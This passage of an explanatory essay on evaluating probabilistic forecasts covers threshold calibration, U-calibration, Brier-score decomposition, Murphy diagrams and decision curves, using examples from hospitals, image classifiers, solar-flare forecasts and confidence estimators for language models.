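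Suppose the hospital books a new patient whenever the current one's forecast chance of leaving within 3 days is at least 70 percent. That chance is 75 percent for type A and 0 for type B. The hospital therefore makes 100 bookings and expects 25 clashes, but it gets 50.

Threshold calibration rules this out by requiring the percentile check to work separately for the cases on each side of any such rule. If F is the forecast distribution, so that F(y₀) is the predicted chance of an outcome no greater than y₀, the condition is

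$$P\big(F(Y)\le c\mid F(y_0)\le t\big)=c$$

for every cutoff y₀, every threshold t and every c. It then also holds for cases with F(y₀) above t. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this is exactly what is needed for users to predict the average loss of every such rule correctly, whatever their costs.

Their procedure resembles the one for multicalibration. It finds the cutoff and threshold with the largest error, splits the cases there, recalibrates each part and repeats. The number of rounds needed to bring the error down to ε is at most proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee covers only the data used for recalibration, though experiments support it for new cases. On hospital records, the average-calibrated forecasts overstated the losses from some booking rules and understated those from others, while the threshold-calibrated forecasts predicted the losses accurately. But predicting a loss accurately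 doesn't reduce it, and even a forecaster who gives every patient the same long-run distribution of stays satisfies the condition.

### U-calibration

A public forecaster may not know who the users are. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, look for forecasts that are safe for everyone, in the sense that nobody would have done much better by following the base-rate forecaster. Every user's losses define a proper score, because someone who acts on a forecast does best on average when the forecast is right. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest total regret over all proper scores ℓ with values between −1 and 1:

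$$\text{UCal}=\max_{\ell}\left[\sum_i\ell(x_i,y_i)-\sum_i\ell(\bar y,y_i)\right]$$

A forecaster can do well on one score and still serve some users badly. Forecaster C had a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster, A, but the owner of the irreplaceable statue lost more by following C than by following A. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the base-rate forecaster on that score while some user suffers a loss that grows in proportion to the number of days. Checking only users who choose between two actions at a single threshold is enough to find the worst regret to within a factor of two.

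Calibrated forecasts are safe in this sense because no user's regret exceeds four times the total calibration error. But forecasts can be safe without being calibrated. The forecaster who says 49 percent when the event never happens and 51 percent when it always does is badly miscalibrated on the exact measure, yet every user does at least as well as they would with a constant forecast of 50 percent.

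U-calibration is a weaker condition than calibration and is easier to guarantee. When the weather is as hard to forecast as possible, the total calibration error over T days grows at least as fast as T^0.528 with any method, and the methods Kleinberg and colleagues cite achieve T^(2/3). Their own method keeps the U-calibration error to about the square root of T. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, their method's U-calibration error would be about 1,000, compared with a calibration error of 10,000 for the methods they cite.

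Comparison with the base-rate forecaster is a low standard, which that forecaster meets by definition. A user with a threshold of 30 percent who takes the forecasts of 49 and 51 percent literally will act every day, although half of the days carry no risk. Recalibrating the forecasts would eliminate this user's losses, but U-calibration doesn't require it.

### How far the series can go

All these conditions except U-calibration depend on a list of groups, tests or users, and one can always make the list longer. Roth and colleagues explain that a model perfectly calibrated within every possible group, including groups of one person, must state each person's true probability. But nobody could check this without observing the outcome many times for every possible description of a person. They also cite Dawid's 1985 theorem that any two forecasters who are calibrated on every selection of cases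 a computer could define must eventually agree. Such forecasters can still disagree substantially over any finite record.

There is no single natural standard of calibration short of getting each individual probability right. If someone faces a known decision and has no information besides the forecast, decision calibration is enough to make trusting the forecast the policy with the best worst-case outcome. An expert who has more information needs the forecast to be calibrated at each level of the expert's own confidence, as in human-aligned calibration. A farmer whose losses vary from night to night needs it to be calibrated on sets of nights with equal utility.

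Even a very long list leaves some people out. Suppose that, after repeated corrections, two models' forecasts differ by at most one percentage point for 99 percent of people, and that Kasey is in the other 1 percent. Roth and colleagues accept that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But because such people are rare, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. The panel may learn something about Kasey that neither model used, but choosing the more favourable forecast leaves the institution just as unsure of Kasey's risk.

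## Judging probabilities by several measures together

All the stronger forms of calibration still compare probabilities with outcomes in some set of cases. An alternative is to report other measures alongside ordinary calibration. A dispute about image classifiers illustrates why this matters. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* compared several ways of recalibrating classifiers, and histogram binning, applied to each class separately, had the lowest classwise calibration error. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) split the Brier scores of the same kind of predictions into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty.

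The table gives Resin's averages over seven classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Resin treated each class as a yes-or-no event and averaged over the classes. All columns except accuracy show values multiplied by 100.

| | Miscalibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
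| Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning almost eliminated the miscalibration term, but it made the classifiers wrong more than half the time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it also reduced miscalibration, but the Brier score worsened from 0.78 to 1.83 and accuracy fell from 95 to 89 percent.

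The cause is the size of the bins. To recalibrate the probability of "fox", histogram binning sorts a set of images by that probability, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces each probability with the share of foxes in its bin. With 5,000 images and 15 bins, each bin holds about 333 images, but only about 50 of the 5,000 are foxes. Even if the classifier gives the 50 foxes the highest probabilities, they share a bin with 283 other images, and every image in that bin gets a probability of 15 percent, including any fox that the classifier had rightly given 99 percent.

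We can check that this accounts for the damage. Resolution equals the average squared frequency minus the squared base rate, so for a classifier that ranks every image perfectly it would be

$$\frac{1}{15}\times0.15^2-0.01^2=0.0014$$

or 0.14 on the table's scale, close to the 0.128 that Resin found. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 7.3, and Resin found 7.2. Accuracy suffers because an image falls into the top bin of six or seven classes on average, which leaves the classifier choosing between nearly equal probabilities. The calibration error stays low throughout, since 15 percent is the correct frequency for the bin.

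After this treatment, an image's 100 probabilities no longer add up to 1. Rescaling them is the usual fix, but the original comparison recommended against it because it made the classwise calibration error worse. Resin doubts that anyone could interpret or use probabilities that don't sum to 1. Rescaling brought resolution back to 0.494 but left accuracy at 48.3 percent. The method was also well calibrated only when each class was checked separately. When Resin compared the whole set of probabilities with the outcomes, histogram binning without rescaling had a miscalibration term of 0.331, ten times that of the original classifiers.

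Isotonic regression avoids the problem because the data determine its bins. It merges neighbouring forecasts only where the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises, so 50 foxes at the top of the list can have their own bin. Its curve still has flat steps, and each step creates ties between forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, for yes-or-no events, recalibrating with a curve that never slopes downward leaves the ranking unchanged except for ties. Resin's smoothed version joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, so different forecasts stay different. With rescaling, as in the table, this version had the best Brier score on both sets of photographs.

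### Miscalibration-resolution plots

Resin plotted the results in a format that Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed for comparing many forecasters at once. Each forecaster is a point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and resolution on the vertical axis, so the best forecasters are at the top left. Because the Brier score is miscalibration minus resolution plus a constant, points with the same score lie on a diagonal line. The base-rate forecaster is at the origin, and forecasters above the diagonal through the origin have better scores than it does. Ideal recalibration moves a point straight to the left.

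These are the coordinates of the four solar-flare forecasts discussed earlier. The last column is the score minus the miscalibration term, a slightly optimistic estimate.

| Source | Miscalibration term | Resolution | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| Korean agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
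| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

Dublin has the worst score, but most of its disadvantage comes from miscalibration. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts should prefer Dublin's to the Korean agency's, but without recalibration the Korean agency's are the better choice on this score.

The plot also gives a different view of the Fragile Families Challenge, a large forecasting contest in which 160 teams used survey data to predict events in families' lives. The organisers concluded that the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For eviction, which happened to 5.9 percent of the 1,103 families in the test, the organisers' benchmark models lie close to the origin, meaning they are well calibrated but have little resolution. Several teams had clearly higher resolution but lost much of the benefit through miscalibration. Dimitriadis and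 colleagues expect those teams' forecasts to beat the benchmarks by a notable margin after recalibration.

### The triptych

When there are only a few forecasters, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing the calibration curve, the ROC curve and the Murphy diagram side by side, which they call a triptych. The calibration curve isolates calibration, and the ROC curve isolates ranking ability. The Murphy diagram plots the average loss of users who take the forecasts literally, for every decision threshold t. It doubles the earlier losses, to 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss, so that the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at a threshold of one half is the error rate.

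Forecaster C, who always says 0 or 100 percent, causes users the same loss at every threshold, so C's Murphy curve is flat at 0.08. The curve for A, who always says 20 percent, rises from 0 to 0.32 at a threshold of 20 percent, then falls back to 0. The area under A's curve is 0.16, twice the area under C's, but A's curve is lower than C's near both ends.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), a study of thunderstorm forecasts, explains that a forecaster whose curve lies below another's at every threshold is better under every proper score. The US agency's curve for solar flares lies below the Korean agency's at every threshold, so nobody choosing between acting and not acting has a reason to prefer the Korean forecasts. The Korean and Dublin curves cross, with Dublin's forecasts better at thresholds up to about 30 percent and the Korean agency's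 better above 50 percent. Forecasters B and D have equal Brier scores, but their curves cross at 27 percent. D is better below that threshold, B is better from there to 60 percent, and they are equally good above 60 percent.

A Murphy curve doesn't show why a forecaster's losses are high, so the other two plots are needed. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined the average recession forecasts in a long-running survey of US economists, covering 195 quarters. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated for both the current quarter and the one a year ahead, so recalibration would do little for them. But the ROC curves worsened steadily as the forecast horizon lengthened, and the year-ahead forecasts had almost no ability to rank quarters by their risk of recession.

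### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers ask a similar question in different units. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a model at threshold t as

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where a true positive is a patient who has the disease and gets the intervention, and a false positive is one who gets it without having the disease. The fraction t/(1 − t) says how much one unnecessary intervention counts against one detected case. At a threshold of 10 percent it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

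In their example, 10 percent of men with a raised result on a blood test have high-grade prostate cancer. A further test detects 40 percent of these cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of the other men. Of every 100 men, four have cancer and test positive, and nine test positive without having it. At a threshold of 10 percent, the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone who tests positive is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03. This is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve plots the net benefit at each threshold and compares it with the two policies that need no test:

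| Threshold | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy for everyone | Biopsy for no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A man worried enough about cancer to want a biopsy at a 5 percent risk does better to have the biopsy without taking the test first. Comparing a model with treating everyone is useful because a model can rank patients well by risk and still lead to worse decisions than treating them all. Vickers and colleagues cite a model that did worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

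Decision curves and Murphy diagrams contain the same information. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that if L is the average loss at threshold t, with losses of t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, then

$$\text{net benefit}=\bar y-\frac{L}{1-t}$$

where ȳ is the base rate. At any one threshold, the model with the lower loss therefore has the higher net benefit.

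### Which thresholds to count

Some researchers let the data choose the threshold, for example by maximising the sum of the share of ill patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this because it treats the two shares as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They base the threshold on the harms of missing an ill patient and of treating a healthy one. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, a common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10 percent, but clinicians from several countries considered anything from 5 to 40 percent reasonable. A surgeon who uses a 5 percent threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, compared with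 up to 1.5 at 40 percent.

Vickers and colleagues likewise want researchers to settle the reasonable range of thresholds before looking at any results. They warn against the common mistake of finding that a model does best between 30 and 40 percent and then telling patients to use a threshold in that range. If a model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, doctors can use it without knowing each patient's preferences. If the net benefit curves cross within the range, the model's benefit is unproven or limited to some patients.

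People who want a single number have to average over thresholds, and then the disagreement is about weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1 percent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 percent. In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the point and average only over a plausible range, from a to b. On the Murphy diagram's scale, the average loss over that range is

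$$\frac{1}{b-a}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\left[(y_i-\tilde x_i)^2-(y_i-\tilde y_i)^2\right]$$

where the tilde means that any value below a becomes a and any value above b becomes b. With a = 0 and b = 1 this is the Brier score. They prefer it to averaging the net benefit, which counts in true positives. Patients with different thresholds disagree about how much a true positive is worth once they subtract the burden of treatment, so an average would mix different units.

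The range of thresholds used for scoring can reverse the ranking of models. Doctors offer tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, and recommended risk thresholds include 1.66, 2 and 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they trained with a 2 percent threshold in mind. That model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but its average loss over thresholds from 1.66 to 3 percent was 18 percent lower than theirs. It is the best of the four for deciding about tamoxifen, but its probabilities are not reliable enough to take literally for other purposes. A score restricted to that range can't detect errors outside it, because it treats forecasts of 5 and 50 percent alike.

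### Choosing models by one measure or two

Two studies show what happens when developers select models by particular measures. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, simulated events whose true probabilities they knew. They trained decision trees of many sizes and picked the best tree by various criteria. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The distribution gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the tree's probabilities and the distribution of the true probabilities.

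| Criterion for choosing the tree | Final groups in the tree | Calibration error | Distribution gap | Mean squared distance from true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 10 | 0.012 | 1.26 | 0.008 |
| Brier score | 31 | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| Distribution gap | 97 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

Selecting by calibration error favoured small trees, which sort cases into few groups and so give many different cases the same probability. Fernandes Machado and colleagues concluded that developers should minimise the distribution gap instead. But the last column shows that trees chosen that way were no closer to the true probabilities of individual cases than trees chosen by calibration error, since a model can have the right mixture of high and low probabilities and assign them to the wrong cases. Trees chosen by the Brier score were half as far from them. The recommendation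 is also hard to follow, because nobody knows the distribution of true probabilities in real data. For ten real datasets, the researchers had to estimate it with another statistical model.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating the probability that an answer is correct, when the answer comes from a language model that writes out its reasoning first. It tests them on 347,496 answers that six openly available models, with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, gave to questions in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Most of the methods train a small separate model on the written reasoning or on the language model's internal states.

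| Method | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text (ETTIN) | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.217 |
| Reads the text and models its steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.148 | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| Simple network linking the steps (GNN-SB-GCN) | 0.150 | 0.653 | 0.216 |
| Detailed network linking the steps (GNN-SR-Transformer) | 0.175 | 0.656 | 0.208 |
| Asks the language model for its confidence (YVCE) | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.307 |

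Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between calibration and ranking ability, because no method was best at both. The trade-off is tiny among the leading methods. ETTIN-HGA loses 0.002 in AUC and improves ECE by 0.012, while each method's AUC varied by 0.03 or more between language models. Their preliminary experiments are better evidence of a trade-off, since tuning the methods for AUC alone often made calibration very poor. The larger problem is that every method ranked answers weakly. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly all the calibration curves were almost flat, so answers with high confidence were hardly more likely to be right than the others.

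The method with the best Brier score is worse than ETTIN-HGA on both ECE and AUC. ECE and AUC are not components of the Brier score, so knowing both does not tell us which method has the better probabilities overall. To tune their methods, Khanmohammadi and colleagues combined the two measures, weighting AUC at 0.6 and calibration at 0.4 to slightly emphasize ranking, but these weights are not based on how the probabilities will be used.

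### Whether one proper score is enough

A proper score combines the two merits without such arbitrary weights, since every proper score is an average of losses from decisions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) concludes that researchers should judge classifiers by a proper score and stop reporting calibration metrics as a measure of a classifier's value. It argues that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. Measuring calibration then serves only as a diagnosis, and if recalibrating would improve the score a lot, the developer should do it.

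The evidence above mostly supports this as advice on choosing between models. The Brier score would have immediately shown the flaw in histogram binning, and the best of the three kinds of tree had the best Brier score. Few researchers follow the advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found proper scores in fewer than 15 percent of those that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

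A single score is less helpful to someone who has to repair or use a forecast. Recalibration would remove most of Dublin's disadvantage but would hardly help the Korean agency, and a reader couldn't tell this from their scores of 0.193 and 0.184 alone. The breast cancer models show the drawback of averaging over decisions that nobody faces. It makes sense to choose between forecasts using a proper score weighted towards plausible thresholds, and to use the decomposition to find what needs fixing.

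Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and, for medical models, recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities given to patients with and without the condition. They warn that good calibration and ranking alone don't justify using a model in practice.

The clinic's model that ignores a genetic marker would still pass all four, because they use only forecasts and outcomes. At a threshold of 30 percent, the model's net benefit is 0.429, compared with 0.286 for treating everyone. Using the marker would raise it to 0.446, but a decision curve shows that gain only if someone has built a model that uses the marker. Finding the error requires a check, such as calibration within groups or an estimate of grouping loss, that also uses the patients' recorded features.

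| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Result for the clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve and ECE | Stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies | Low resolution, and errors that cancel among cases with similar forecasts | Both points on the diagonal; ECE of 0 |
| ROC curve and AUC | Poor ranking | Miscalibration and the costs of errors | AUC of 0.90 |
| Brier score | Miscalibration and low resolution together | Which of the two is at fault, and losses at a particular threshold | 0.09, against 0.25 for the base rate |
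| Miscalibration-resolution plot | Whether recalibration would help | Whether the recorded features allow more resolution | Miscalibration 0, resolution 0.16 |
| Murphy diagram | Thresholds at which a rival forecast is better | Improvements that no available rival has made | Flat at 0.10 for thresholds from 10 to 90 percent |
| Net benefit and decision curve | Thresholds at which treating everyone or no one is better | Improvements that no available rival has made | Better than both policies at a threshold of 30 percent |
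| Calibration within groups | Errors in the groups on the list | Errors in groups that nobody listed or recorded | 10 percent stated and 55 percent observed for low-risk patients with the marker |
| Grouping-loss estimate | Different risks behind the same stated probability | Differences within the regions it compares, and large errors that affect few people | 0.011 if the regions separate patients by the marker |
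| Test on later patients or another hospital | Changes in the patients or their records | Changes that come after the test | Unknown until someone runs it |
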